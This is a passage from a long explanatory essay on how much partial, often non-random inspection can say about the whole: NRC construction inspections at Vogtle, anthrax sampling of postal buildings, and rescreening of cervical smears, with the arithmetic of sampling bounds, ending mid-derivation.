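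The same selection gives a poor estimate of the total. Fourteen faults in 160 is 8.75%, which would imply 35 faults in the whole list, when there are only 20. A random sample would find 8 in 160 on average, which gives the correct total of 20.

The estimate can also be too low. If builders take most care over the work that experts rank highest, there might be only 2 false clearances in the top 160 and 18 in the rest. Scaling up from the targeted inspection would then give a total of 5. The result would still support an upper limit on the total if the targeted items were sure to be at least as error-prone as the others, but the NRC's ranking gives little assurance of that. The ranking was based on the value of inspecting each ITAAC, with a heavy weight on safety significance, so an ITAAC could rank highly because a fault would be disastrous, even if a fault was unlikely. Apostolakis's objection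 at Diablo Canyon, that managers may give their best engineers the most demanding work, could therefore apply here too.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US public companies, is more explicit about this limit. It chooses most of the audits it reviews by risk and some at random. In its inspection reports, it cautions that these are not necessarily a representative sample of a firm's audits, and that its findings apply only to the parts inspectors reviewed. A firm with deficiencies in a fifth of its inspected audits may therefore have a much lower rate overall, or conceivably a higher one. The PCAOB can limit its findings this way because it doesn't have to certify all of a firm's audits, whereas the NRC had to reach a conclusion about every ITAAC, including those it had not inspected.

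The NRC had no random sample for comparison, so it did not measure whether targeting at Vogtle found more problems per hour. It plausibly did, which matters because inspection took thousands of hours. The NRC had estimated 15,000 hours of direct ITAAC inspection for each unit. Unit 3 took about 19,350 hours, 29% more than estimated, and Unit 4 took about 10,200, 32% less.

### Faults that are likely to escape

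Targeting can also deter carelessness, because a contractor who expects inspectors at the most important jobs has an extra reason to do them well. But the incentive is weaker for jobs that inspectors are unlikely to visit, and outsiders can partly predict which jobs those are. The NRC staff's magazine article includes guidelines for ranking safety significance, under which a test ranks above an analysis and a diesel generator ranks above the building that houses it. A contractor could guess that inspectors are less likely to check an analysis of the building. Even if nobody exploits the pattern, inspectors are more likely to miss an honest mistake in that analysis than one in a test of the generator.

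The NRC originally had a partial safeguard against this. The Commission had asked for inspections across the full range of significance, with more effort at the higher end, and the staff required at least one targeted ITAAC in every family. During construction, they dropped that rule as unnecessary and stopped targeting ITAAC with low risk and low inspection value. This saved effort, but they learned less about the low-ranked work. A small random sample would have preserved some of that knowledge. At 40% coverage, 239 ITAAC would be untargeted. If inspectors checked 59 of them at random and found no unmet criteria, they could claim with 95% confidence that at most 10 of the 239 were unmet.

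The main complaint about targeting at Vogtle was that construction schedules kept changing, so inspectors wasted time "chasing" preselected ITAAC whose work had been rescheduled. Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend that future programmes drop the preselected list and let inspectors choose a representative sample within each area of construction, which they expect to provide equal assurance. If inspectors choose from whatever work is under way when they visit, they will have a convenience sample, with the same weakness as a haphazard one. Inspectors could keep the flexibility by listing the jobs available each week and drawing some of them at random. If every job appeared on at least one list and inspectors recorded its chance of selection, the results would also support an estimate of the error rate.

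## Clearing buildings after anthrax: combining chosen and random samples

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several members of the media. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. The letters contaminated the sorting offices that handled them, and other mail carried spores further through the postal network. Government agencies had to decide which postal buildings were safe. Like the NRC at Vogtle, they mostly looked where they thought a problem was likely. When every sample from a building came back negative, they usually treated the building as free of anthrax.

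Each of these determinations concerned a whole building, but the samples came from small patches of its surfaces. *Anthrax Detection* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, reviewed how the US Postal Service, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and other agencies had sampled 286 postal facilities. The agencies found anthrax in 23 and none in the other 263. GAO concluded that the negative results deserved little confidence, because the agencies had chosen the spots by judgement and nobody had validated the tests.

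### Wallingford

GAO's main example was a large sorting centre in Wallingford, Connecticut. Postal officials didn't expect to find anthrax there and first tested it as a precaution. They tested it again after a postal customer fell ill with inhalation anthrax, and then CDC took over.

| Date in 2001 | Agency and method | Samples | From bar-code sorting machines | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Postal Service, dry swabs | 53 | 1 | 0 |
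| 21 November | Postal Service, dry swabs | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| 25 November | CDC, moistened swabs | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| 28 November | CDC, swabs, wet wipes and vacuums | 202 | 130 | 6 |

All six positive samples came from sorting machines, and one contained about 3 million spores. The centre had 13 of these machines, but only 15 of the first 177 samples came from them, and none came from the machine that later yielded the sample with 3 million spores. Another machine, which sorted the sick customer's mail, first tested positive in its fifth round of sampling, on 2 December. The following April, the Postal Service took samples on a grid among the pipes, ducts and beams high above the floor, and found a few more spores.

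GAO argued that negative results from targeted samples can't show with any stated confidence whether a building is contaminated, and that results from random samples could. Wallingford supports the claim about targeted samples better than the claim about random ones, because the round that finally found anthrax was also targeted. In that round CDC took more samples, used better tools and concentrated on the sorting machines, so we can't tell which change led to the discovery.

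Random sampling might also have missed the spores. If the first 177 samples had been taken at random and the tests had been perfect, the zero-error rule would have supported a claim that at most 1.7% of the surface was contaminated. Spores confined to parts of a few machines could easily cover less than that.

### The case for looking in likely places

CDC replied that it needed to find contamination quickly, because antibiotics work best soon after exposure. Laboratories were also short of capacity. At the Morgan postal facility in New York, CDC took only 56 swabs because the city's health department was overwhelmed with samples. CDC argued that if investigators find nothing in the places most likely to be contaminated, they are unlikely to find anything elsewhere.

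GAO called this reasonable at face value, but said it depends on whether investigators have identified the source correctly and whether their tests can detect low levels of spores. CDC agreed that targeted sampling doesn't support statistical inferences. A CDC official knew of no literature showing that statistical sampling worked better for a first assessment, and GAO found no empirical evidence that targeted sampling worked better.

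GAO proposed using both chosen and random samples. Investigators would draw up a random sampling plan at the start but first test the places most likely to be contaminated. If those samples were positive, doctors could act at once. If they were negative, the laboratories would test the remaining samples in the plan, which could wait because spores keep well in storage. This would preserve most of the speed CDC wanted, though it would require many more tests in buildings that turned out to be clean.

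The two sides also disagreed about the buildings already declared clean. In May 2003 testimony, GAO recommended that the Postal Service reassess the risk in them and reconsider retesting. A working group of agencies and postal unions decided in 2004 that no more tests were warranted. It pointed out that no postal worker or customer had caught anthrax since November 2001, and said that nobody had declared a facility clean solely because of a single sampling result. According to GAO's data, however, agencies had sampled 254 of the negative facilities only once, and had used only dry swabs in 164 of those.

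GAO accepted that the risk was probably low by then, but the absence of illness didn't show that the tests had been reliable. The Postal Service could have checked the earlier tests by retesting a random 59 of the 254 buildings with better methods. If it had found no spores, it could have claimed with 95% confidence that at most 11 buildings were contaminated, assuming that the new tests never missed a contaminated building.

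### A model that counts both kinds of sample

CDC's argument about likely places contains a real inference that statisticians can quantify. Sego, Anderson and colleagues (2007) did so in *An Environmental Sampling Model for Combining Judgment and Randomly Placed Samples*, written at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington state. Their model is for areas that investigators already expect to be clean because they have been decontaminated or are far from the source. It shows how many random samples investigators need to add to those they chose by judgement.

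Investigators divide all the surfaces into *N* cells, each the area that one sample covers. They mark *n*₁ cells as high-risk and sample all of them, then randomly sample *n*₂ of the remaining cells, which are low-risk. If any sample is positive, the area fails and the plan ends.

The model treats each chosen, high-risk cell as contaminated with probability θ and each low-risk cell as contaminated with probability θ/*r*. Investigators have to supply *r* themselves. If they set *r* = 3, they assume a high-risk cell is three times as likely to be contaminated as a low-risk one.

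Investigators don't know θ, so they give it a prior with density

β(1 − θ)^(β − 1)

If β = 1, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A larger β puts more weight on values near zero. Before any sampling, the expected value of θ is 1/(1 + β).

For a given θ, all the chosen samples are clean with probability (1 − θ)^*n*₁ and all the random ones with probability (1 − θ/*r*)^*n*₂. The posterior is the prior multiplied by both probabilities and rescaled to total 1, and it gives more weight to lower values of θ than the prior does. The clean chosen samples therefore also lower the estimated contamination rate of the low-risk cells, because that rate is θ/*r*.

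The last step is to predict how many of the *M* = *N* − *n*₁ − *n*₂ unsampled cells are contaminated. The 2007 version did this by numerical integration. PNNL has since published a direct formula. Written out as a product, the probability *C* that at most *k* unsampled cells are contaminated is

*C* = 1 − [*M*/(*M* + *B*)] × [(*M* − 1)/(*M* + *B* − 1)] × … × [(*M* − *k*)/(*M* + *B* − *k*)]

where

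*B* = *n*₂ + *rn*₁ + *r*(β + 1) − 1

Unlike an ordinary confidence level, *C* depends on the prior.

*B* is roughly the number of clean random samples equivalent to all the evidence. Each clean random sample adds 1 to *B*, each clean chosen sample adds *r*, and the prior adds *r*(β + 1) − 1. In a large area, the probability that more than a fraction *p* of the low-risk cells are contaminated is about (1 − *p*)^*B*, which is the zero-error formula with *B* in place of *n*.

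### Fifty random samples in a small office

Sego and colleagues worked through an example with an office measuring eight feet in each direction, whose surfaces are divided into 3,568 cells of 100 square centimetres. The goal is a 95% probability that at least 99% of the cells are clean, so at most 35 may be contaminated. Investigators choose 25 high-risk cells and set *r* to 3. They also judge there is a 70% chance that all 25 will be clean. Under the prior, that chance is β/(β + 25), so β is 58.3.

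The chosen samples contribute 3 × 25 = 75 to *B* and the prior contributes 177. With 50 random samples, *B* reaches 302 and *C* is just over 95%, while with 49, *C* is just under 95%. If all 75 samples (25 chosen and 50 random) are clean, the investigators can state a 95% probability that at least 99% of the office has no detectable contamination.

Most of that probability comes from the assumptions. Before any sampling, the formula gives an 83% probability that at most 35 of the low-risk cells are contaminated. The 25 clean chosen samples raise it to 92%, and the 50 clean random samples raise it to 95%. The prior accounts for 177 of the 302 units of evidence, more than the two sets of samples combined.

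### Ordinary acceptance sampling as a special case

If investigators choose no samples by judgement, *n*₁ is 0 and *r* can be set to 1. The model then reduces to a Bayesian form of acceptance sampling that other statisticians had already published, as PNNL notes. With *n* random samples, *B* is *n* + β.

Now let β shrink towards zero. *B* approaches *n*, *M* + *B* approaches *N*, and the product in the formula becomes

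(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …

with *k* + 1 terms. This is the hypergeometric probability that a random sample of *n* misses all of *k* + 1 contaminated cells. The model therefore gives the same sample size as an ordinary zero-error plan. Sego, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Acceptance sampling using judgmental and randomly selected samples*, describe ordinary acceptance sampling as essentially a special case of their model.

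A β close to zero means that the investigators expect nearly every cell to be contaminated. The ordinary plan needs no prior, but it requires as many samples as a Bayesian plan with this very pessimistic prior. When there are many cells, using a uniform prior instead makes little difference to the number of samples. In the 2007 comparison, showing that 95% of 10,000 cells were clean took 58 samples with the uniform prior and 59 with the ordinary plan.

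### How far the answer moves

The assumptions matter much more when investigators use a larger *r* or a more optimistic prior. The table shows how many random samples the office needs under PNNL's formula if everything else stays the same.

| Prior chance that all 25 chosen samples are clean | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (uniform prior) | 258 | 233 | 208 | 159 |
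| 50% | 236 | 189 | 142 | 48 |
| 70% | 205 | 128 | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2007, Sego and colleagues advised against setting *r* above 5 or this prior chance above 90% without evidence. Every combination in the table stays within those limits, yet the number of random samples needed ranges from 0 to 258. Where it is 0, the prior and the 25 chosen samples are enough by themselves.

With the same 75 clean samples, the probability that the office meets the 99% target depends on the assumptions. It is 95% with *r* = 3 and the 70% prior, 74% if the chosen cells are no riskier than the others (*r* = 1), and 54% if the prior is also uniform.

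Investigators can also get the wrong sample size by confusing two definitions of the prior. In the 2007 version, the prior is the chance that *all* the chosen samples will be clean. In Visual Sample Plan, PNNL's sampling software, it is the chance that a *single* chosen sample will be clean. For the office, a 70% prior under the first definition is equivalent to 98.3% under the second. An investigator who entered 70% in the software would end up taking 205 random samples instead of 50. That mistake errs on the safe side, but using the single-sample figure in the 2007 version would lead to too few samples.

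The software has a partial safeguard against very strong priors. With some settings, the formula would require fewer random samples in a larger area than in a smaller one, which makes no sense, so the software recommends a stricter target. For the 90% prior with *r* = 2, it would recommend aiming for 99.6% clean instead of 99%, which would again require random samples.

Showing that the whole office is clean takes many samples under any plausible assumption. With the 70% prior and *r* = 3, a 95% probability that no unsampled cell is contaminated requires 3,354 random samples from the 3,543 low-risk cells. Raising *r* to 10 lowers this only to 3,325.

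### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Experts who use the model must state, as a number *r*, how much they think their judgement is worth. A critic can then ask why *r* is 3 and recalculate the result with *r* = 1. The opponents at Diablo Canyon had no such number to dispute, so this is an improvement even if the first value of *r* is only a guess.

The samples can't confirm the investigators' guess about how much more often high-risk cells are contaminated. To estimate that, they need to find some contamination, but the model's 95% confidence claim applies only when they have found none. They would expect clean samples from a clean room whether their judgement about the risky places was good or bad.

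Of the 202 samples taken at Wallingford on 28 November, 130 came from sorting machines, including all six positives. This fits the experts' view that the machines were riskier, but it is weak evidence, because all six positives would have come from the machines about 7% of the time even if every sample had been equally likely to be positive. Data from many contaminated buildings might support a reasonable range for *r*, provided the next building resembled them.

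The model also assumes that investigators have found and sampled every high-risk cell. The first three rounds at Wallingford would have failed this condition. If investigators had entered the 177 negative samples as if they covered every high-risk cell, each would have counted as *r* clean random samples, although none came from the machine with the most spores.

The method also assumes that cells are contaminated independently of each other. PNNL says that if nearby cells tend to be alike, the method requires more samples than necessary. That seems doubtful for the chosen samples, because 25 clean swabs from one desk may provide little evidence about the other risky places in the room, yet the model counts them as 25 independent results. At Byron, repeated checks on the same inspector lost much of their value for the same reason.

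Random samples are less affected by these problems. If the office needs 258 random samples under a uniform prior with *r* = 1, an agency that takes 258 can make its claim without relying on anyone's knowledge of where spores collect. An agency that takes 50 should publish both figures, so that readers can see how much sampling the experts' assumptions have replaced.

### Tests that miss spores

All these calculations assume that a test on a contaminated cell comes back positive. In December 2001, CDC and the Postal Service compared sampling methods at the heavily contaminated Brentwood sorting office in Washington, D.C. According to GAO, dry swabs missed spores more than two-thirds of the time when wipes and vacuums found them. The Postal Service had used dry swabs for most of its samples.

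If a test detects contamination in only a third of contaminated cells, a random draw reveals contamination with probability *p*/3 instead of *p*. Ruling out 1% contamination then takes 898 clean samples instead of 299. Investigators can make this adjustment if they know the test's detection rate.

In 2001, the people sampling buildings for anthrax didn't know how efficiently their methods collected spores. Later studies answered some of the questions, but a 2004 study that GAO described found that sampling efficiency varied from 1% to 85%, depending on the surface and the collection tool. Another study found that macrofoam swabs worked better than cotton, polyester or rayon ones when laboratories processed them in certain ways. GAO wanted the whole process validated, from collecting a sample to analysing it, because spores can be lost at any stage.

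One way to do this is to send known positive and negative samples through every stage without changing the procedure. An expert whom GAO consulted said that at an error rate of 1%, it would take 100 such samples to detect one mistake. That is only an average, and by the zero-error rule the laboratories would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security coordinate this validation and invest in random sampling strategies. The department agreed that validation was needed but said it would define its requirements before comparing targeted and random sampling. GAO returned to the issue in testimony published as *Anthrax Detection: DHS Cannot Ensure That Sampling Activities Will Be Validated*.

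Guidance had meanwhile moved partway towards GAO's position. After Wallingford, CDC recommended wet wipes and vacuums for investigating large facilities. A draft guide from the National Response Team, a group of federal agencies chaired by the Environmental Protection Agency, accepted targeted sampling where investigators know the source of contamination and isolate it quickly. Otherwise, it said, the plan should include statistically based sampling.

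For combining chosen and random samples, PNNL recommends setting *r* between 1.5 and 5 and erring on the low side. The priors it allows range from a uniform prior, which it calls very conservative, to one that gives a single chosen sample a 99.9% chance of being clean. In the office example, the most optimistic prior would require no random samples even at *r* = 1.5, although the software would then recommend a stricter target. ISO also offers guidance on deriving a prior for acceptance sampling. For anthrax, the most useful source for a prior would be results from earlier clean-ups, including those where the first round of tests was wrong.

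## Cervical smears: rescreening a tenth of the negative results

A second examination can also miss an error. Laboratories that read cervical smears have long dealt with this problem, because US rules require them to re-examine at least a tenth of the smears they read as negative.

For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory prepares them on a slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, then searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. A negative result means the screener judged that the slide contains none, and it is a false clearance if the screener missed some. The woman's result is also wrong if the clinician didn't collect the abnormal cells, but rereading the slide can't reveal that error.

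US rules require a senior reviewer to confirm any slide that a screener reads as abnormal, so false alarms get a second review. Most negative results don't, and the woman may not have another test for years. *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* traced 1,460 invasive cancers diagnosed within three years of a smear in Poland's screening programme. Of these, 399 (27%) followed a normal result.

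### Pap mills

In the 1980s the Wall Street Journal ran a series of articles on laboratories doing substandard work on smears. The broadcast *The Pap Test*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, describes this as the start of a crisis. Screeners at some laboratories, known as Pap mills, read four times as many specimens as experts recommended, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*. Some companies paid screeners by the specimen.

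The Tarzana laboratory, Central Pathology Services, was the largest in Southern California and processed about 2,600 smears a day. Federal officials drew 1,200 specimens at random and found that it had misread 45, or nearly 4%, according to the newspaper article *U.S. Decertifies Pap Smear Lab*. California officials gave a figure of 21%, also from a random selection, according to *Pap Smear Warning to Go to Other States*. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two agencies may have sampled different periods. They may also have counted different kinds of mistake, since selecting smears at random doesn't define what counts as one.

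Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, after several women died of cervical cancer following false negative results from high-volume laboratories. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) reports that three professional societies opposed the law. Specialists had argued that the two main professional bodies had accredited none of the laboratories responsible.

### The 10% rule

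The rule, reprinted in guidance to laboratory inspectors from CMS (2025), the federal agency that enforces the law, requires laboratories to review at least 10% of the cases that screeners interpret as negative. They must select cases at random from the total caseload and include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced screener reviews the cases before the laboratory reports the results. CMS says the original screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will choose. New York applies the 10% to each screener separately, according to its public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2016). This helps because errors cluster by person, as they did at Byron.

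A laboratory can select high-risk patients' slides for rescreening at a higher, known rate and still have a random sample, as with high-hazard approvals. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* says that focused review is useful for finding problem areas, but that only random rescreening can be used to calculate a laboratory's false-negative rate.

Focused selection is still common. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, reports that under an accreditation checklist the rescreened 10% should now include negative smears from women who had first tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers.

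The rule sets no number of errors at which the laboratory must reread the rest, so it isn't an acceptance sampling plan. If a random tenth contains one false negative, the best estimate is that the whole batch contains ten. The laboratory can correct that one but may still report the other nine. It must compare each screener's results with the laboratory's overall figures and use the reviews when it sets each screener's workload, which cannot exceed 100 slides a day.

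### What a tenth can miss

CDC calculates the false-negative rate as a share of all the abnormal slides. In its example, a laboratory reads 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal ones, and a rescreen of the other 980 finds five more. The false-negative rate is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. CDC regards 5% as about the best that manual screening can achieve, and says a rate above 20% may indicate a problem.

Yet only 5 of the 980 clearances, or 0.5%, were false, and the laboratory read 99.5% of all its slides correctly. Overall accuracy can therefore be high despite a serious problem. After an inspection found deficiencies at a Rhode Island hospital in 1993, the hospital arranged a review of almost 30,000 slides, which showed that its laboratory had been correct in 99.4% of cases. CDC cites this as evidence that rescreening everything is rarely productive, but the figure doesn't show what share of the abnormal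 slides the laboratory had missed.

Because false clearances are so rare, a random tenth easily misses them. If 1,000 negatives include 5 false ones, the probability that a random 100 contains none of the five is

(900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) = 59%

The laboratory will usually see a clean result, even if the second reader never makes a mistake.

Rescreening a fixed percentage also provides the least evidence about new and part-time screeners, because they have read fewer slides. A random tenth misses any particular false clearance with probability 0.9, so it misses all *D* of them with probability of about 0.9^*D*, however many slides the screener has read. This probability falls below 5% only at about *D* = 29. If rescreening a tenth of a screener's 6,798 negatives finds no false clearances, there are at most 28 among them, at 95% confidence, or 0.4% of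 the total. For a screener with 281 negatives, the limit is 27, or nearly 10%.

To see how well the rule can identify a poor screener, suppose two screeners each read 10,000 slides, 240 of them abnormal. The good one misses 5% of the abnormal slides (12) and the poor one misses 20% (48). The laboratory investigates anyone with three or more errors in a random tenth of their negatives. If the second reader caught every error, the laboratory would investigate the poor screener about 87% of the time and the good one 11% of the time. That is a reasonable test, but it requires at least 100 full working days of slides from each screener. After 1,000 slides, rescreening would probably not yet have found any of the poor screener's errors.

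Federal inspections can have the same weakness. CDC describes special surveys in which outside screeners reread a random sample of at least 0.1% of a laboratory's annual volume, with a minimum of 100 specimens. If 0.5% of a laboratory's negatives were false, a random sample of 100 negatives would include no false ones 61% of the time. Of the 263 laboratories surveyed from 1989 to 1996, 108 (41%) had serious deficiencies. That percentage isn't an estimate for all laboratories, because complaints prompted some of the surveys.

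### When the second reader misses it too

These calculations assume that the second reader recognises every false clearance. *Re-check sensitivity*, written *s*, is the probability that they recognise one when they meet it. As with the anthrax swabs, a random check then reveals an error with probability *ps* instead of *p*, so the probability that *n* checks reveal nothing is

(1 − *ps*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/(*ns*).

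| Re-check sensitivity | Upper bound after 59 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 0.8 | 6.2% | 74 |
| 0.6 | 8.3% | 99 |
| 0.3 | 16.5% | 199 |

For smears, *s* may be near the bottom of this table. According to Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most US laboratories calculate from rescreening that they catch well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies find that only around 80% are caught. They attribute the difference to the insensitivity of the rescreen, citing a trial in which its sensitivity was only 30% for the mildest category of abnormality and 0% for anything more serious. Serious misses are rare, so the zero may rest on few slides. But if *s* really were zero for serious abnormalities, no number of clean checks would support any bound on how many were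 missed.

A low *s* makes the first screener look better. Suppose a screener catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides, and a colleague rereads all the negatives with *s* = 0.3 and finds 6 of the 20 missed slides. The laboratory now knows of 86 abnormal slides, of which the screener caught 80, so it calculates a sensitivity of 93%.

A reader who catches 80% of abnormal slides could recognise only 30% of those a colleague missed, because the missed slides are harder than average. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of the 100 abnormal slides are easy and any reader catches 95% of them, while 20 are hard and any reader catches 20%. The first reader catches 76 easy slides and 4 hard ones, which is 80% overall, and misses 4 easy and 16 hard ones. A second reader of equal skill, working independently, would catch on average 3.8 of the missed easy slides and 3.2 of the missed hard ones. That is 7 out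 of 20, so *s* is only 35%.

### Seeding the pile with known cases

A laboratory can measure *s* by *seeding*, which means mixing known abnormal slides into the pile for re-examination and counting how many the second reader recognises as abnormal. At least two laboratories in Wales did this to test their reviews, according to *Technological advances*, an account of the Welsh screening programme.

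The estimate of *s* is uncertain too. If a reader recognises 12 of 20 seeded slides, the estimate is 0.6, but the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower 95% limit of 0.39. With that limit in place of the estimate, the upper bound calculated from 59 clean checks rises to about 13%. Confidence in the combined claim is at least 90% instead of 95%, because either limit could be wrong. If the reader recognises 60 of 100 seeded slides, the lower limit is 0.51 and the bound is just under 10%.

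The seeds also have to be as hard to read as the errors the laboratory is looking for. Slides full of obvious cancer cells would give a high *s* that doesn't apply to the slides screeners miss. A better source is slides that a screener once read as negative and that later turned out to be abnormal. US laboratories already look for these, because the rules require them to review any negative slides they still have from the previous five years when a patient has a serious abnormality. Staff would need to remove old marks and labels so the reader couldn't tell the seeds from the rest.

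### Looking briefly at every slide

British laboratories adopted a different check, in which a second person looks quickly at every slide the first called negative or inadequate. Researchers first proposed this *rapid rescreening* for routine use in 1995, at about 60 seconds per slide. According to *Technological advances*, experts recommended it over rereading 10% at normal speed because it was as sensitive in preventing false negatives. By 1999 every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used some form of it.

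Rereading a tenth of the slides finds at most about a tenth of the errors on average, even if the reader is perfect. Rapid rescreening of every negative slide finds more if its sensitivity, *s*, is above 10%. If 1,000 negatives included five false clearances and rapid rescreening had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five only 3% of the time. Rescreening all 1,000 would take nearly 17 hours, compared with at least 8 hours to reread 100 slides at the fastest pace that US rules allow. Because rapid rescreening covers every negative slide, any claim about the remaining errors depends entirely on *s*.

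In a variant called *rapid prescreening*, one screener looks at each slide quickly, and a different screener then reads it in full without knowing the first result. The abnormal slides found by the full reading serve as known cases for measuring how often the quick look misses abnormalities. Renshaw and his co-authors studied 51,792 routine smears at McGill University Health Center in Montreal over 16 months. Prescreeners generally spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide and left no marks on it. If either reader flagged a slide, pathologists made the final diagnosis.

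The researchers then corrected the false-negative rate of the full reading by dividing it by the sensitivity of the quick look. If the quick look catches half of the abnormal slides, for example, an apparent rate of 6% becomes 12%. After this correction, the laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the second, and individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. Those figures are more believable than 95%, but the correction is accurate only if the quick look catches abnormal slides that the full reading missed as often as those that the full reading caught. If the same slides are hard for both readers, the true sensitivity is lower.

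The study also tested whether laboratories could identify poor screeners without rereading any smears, by looking for screeners who reported unusually few abnormalities. This worked well when the laboratory was performing badly. Among 11 screeners in the first period, the correlation between the rate of abnormal results and sensitivity was 0.83. Among 15 in the second period it was only 0.28, and in a subgroup with an overall sensitivity of 95% it was about zero.

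### Letting a computer choose

In Vivo (1996), a trade publication, reported that the federal regulator had confirmed that laboratories could use one automated system to select slides for quality control review. If the system can recognise suspicious slides, the tenth it selects will contain far more than a tenth of the errors. If each false clearance had a 60% chance of selection (an invented figure), five false clearances would all escape selection about 1% of the time, compared with 59% for a random tenth.

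But as with the NRC's targeted inspections at Vogtle, the laboratory can't estimate the total number of errors by scaling up the number found in that tenth. Finding no errors there supports an upper bound on the total only if someone has measured how well the computer concentrates errors in the slides it selects, or if the laboratory also rereads a random sample of the slides it didn't select.

### Readers who know the first verdict

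In the US review, the second reader knows the first verdict because the pile contains only slides already read as negative. CDC says that generally fewer than 1% of rescreened slides turn out to be abnormal, so a reader who expects to find nothing will nearly always be right. That expectation is a plausible reason for the low sensitivity of rescreening. Mixing in known abnormal slides could help by making the pile less predictable, but the rule doesn't require it.

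*Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease* reports that reviewers in England re-examined 3,759 slides that laboratories had called normal in women who later had cervical cancer. The reviewers judged only 45% to be normal and graded 23% as seriously abnormal. These slides were far from a random sample of negatives, so the result doesn't give an error rate for English laboratories. Reviewers in audits of this kind also know that the woman had cancer, as Lei, Falcaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*. This can bias them towards finding errors, because they may look harder or interpret doubtful cells differently.

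A Polish audit avoided this by blind re-examination. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes how the auditors identified 613 possible false negatives and selected another 1,226 slides at random to mix with them. Three expert pathologists read the mixture. But the experts received only 431 of the 613, because laboratories refused or were unable to provide the rest. After further exclusions, the analysis covered 374. The auditors compared these with the missing slides, found little difference in their recorded characteristics, and assumed that their conclusions applied to all 613. That comparison can't show whether laboratories had kept back the slides they had read worst.

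Blinding doesn't help if both readers miss the same abnormalities. If a laboratory has trained all its screeners to dismiss a certain kind of abnormal cell, *s* is close to zero for that kind, whatever its average. The problem may not show up in the laboratory's own records. Lei and colleagues criticise a measure that counts a negative result as false if the next round of screening finds a lesion. A poor provider tends to miss the lesion again, so it records fewer false negatives and looks better than it is. The researchers also note that rapid review relies on another subjective reading that nobody checks against tissue samples. To find abnormalities that all its screeners miss, a laboratory needs cases identified some other way, such as slides from women whose biopsies later showed disease.

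## What can be claimed when selection was not random

In all five cases, people checked part of a body of work and drew a conclusion about the whole. The cases differ in who chose the part and what connected it to the rest.

| Case | Who chose what to check | Main claim | Assumption that carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon | Independent engineers, by judgement | Reasonable assurance that the whole design met the licence criteria | Serious errors elsewhere would share causes with the errors found |
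| Byron | The plant's owner, by a fixed rule, with additions by an NRC inspector | The old inspectors were competent and their work adequate | Unchecked inspectors resembled checked ones, and competent inspectors find serious defects |
| Vogtle | NRC panels, by ranking | Every acceptance criterion was met | The licensee's own process was reliable where inspectors didn't look |
| Anthrax | Postal and health agencies, by likely location | The building was free of anthrax | Any spores would be in the likely places, and the tests would detect them |
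| Cervical smears | The laboratory, partly at random | Screeners catch well over 95% of abnormal slides | The second reader recognises what the first one missed |

For the smears, the weak point is the second reading. In the other four cases, the assumption was about work that nobody had checked. It may have been correct each time, but nobody stated it as a number, so nobody could calculate how much weaker the claim would be if the assumption were slightly wrong.

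In the earlier example, the organisation had 200 approvals, and its reviewer rechecked 59 of them and found none wrong. We assume for now that the reviewer recognises every false clearance.

### No assumption

The 59 checked approvals are correct, but each of the other 141 could be wrong. Between 0 and 141 of the 200 approvals are therefore false clearances, or up to 70.5%. Econometricians call such a range an *identified set*. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Kline and Masten, 2025) defines it for a finite population as every value that fits the data and the assumptions.

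The range would be the same if the reviewer had drawn the 59 files at random. Kline and Masten show this for randomised experiments, where randomisation makes the two groups likely to be similar but can't guarantee it, so it strictly rules nothing out. If 141 of the files were false clearances, a random 59 could miss all of them, but only one of the roughly 3 × 10^51 possible sets of 59 would do so. The confidence claim relies on that improbability, which no longer applies if the organisation picks the files itself, because it can hand over the 59 good ones.

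Checking more files narrows the range only by reducing the number left unchecked. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) examines the same problem in Illinois, which had tested about 0.5% of its population. Without an assumption about the untested people, the range of possible infection rates was at least 99.5 percentage points wide.

One way to narrow the range is to limit how much the two groups can differ. If the error rate among the unchecked approvals is at most *K* above the rate among the checked ones, at most 141*K* approvals are wrong. If *K* is 7 percentage points, fewer than 10 are wrong. In a randomised experiment, Kline and Masten calculate a suitable *K* from the randomisation. A reviewer who chose the files by judgement needs other evidence, such as the gap in error rates between checked and unchecked files in an earlier year when someone eventually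 rechecked everything.

### Checking the riskiest items first

Reviewers often say that they looked where errors were most likely. More precisely, the *risk-first* assumption is that each checked approval was at least as likely to be wrong as any unchecked one. If errors are also independent, this assumption is enough to establish a bound.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that approval *i* is wrong, before anyone rechecks it, and let *q* be the average of these probabilities over the 141 unchecked approvals. Every checked approval then has a probability of at least *q*, so the chance that all 59 are correct is

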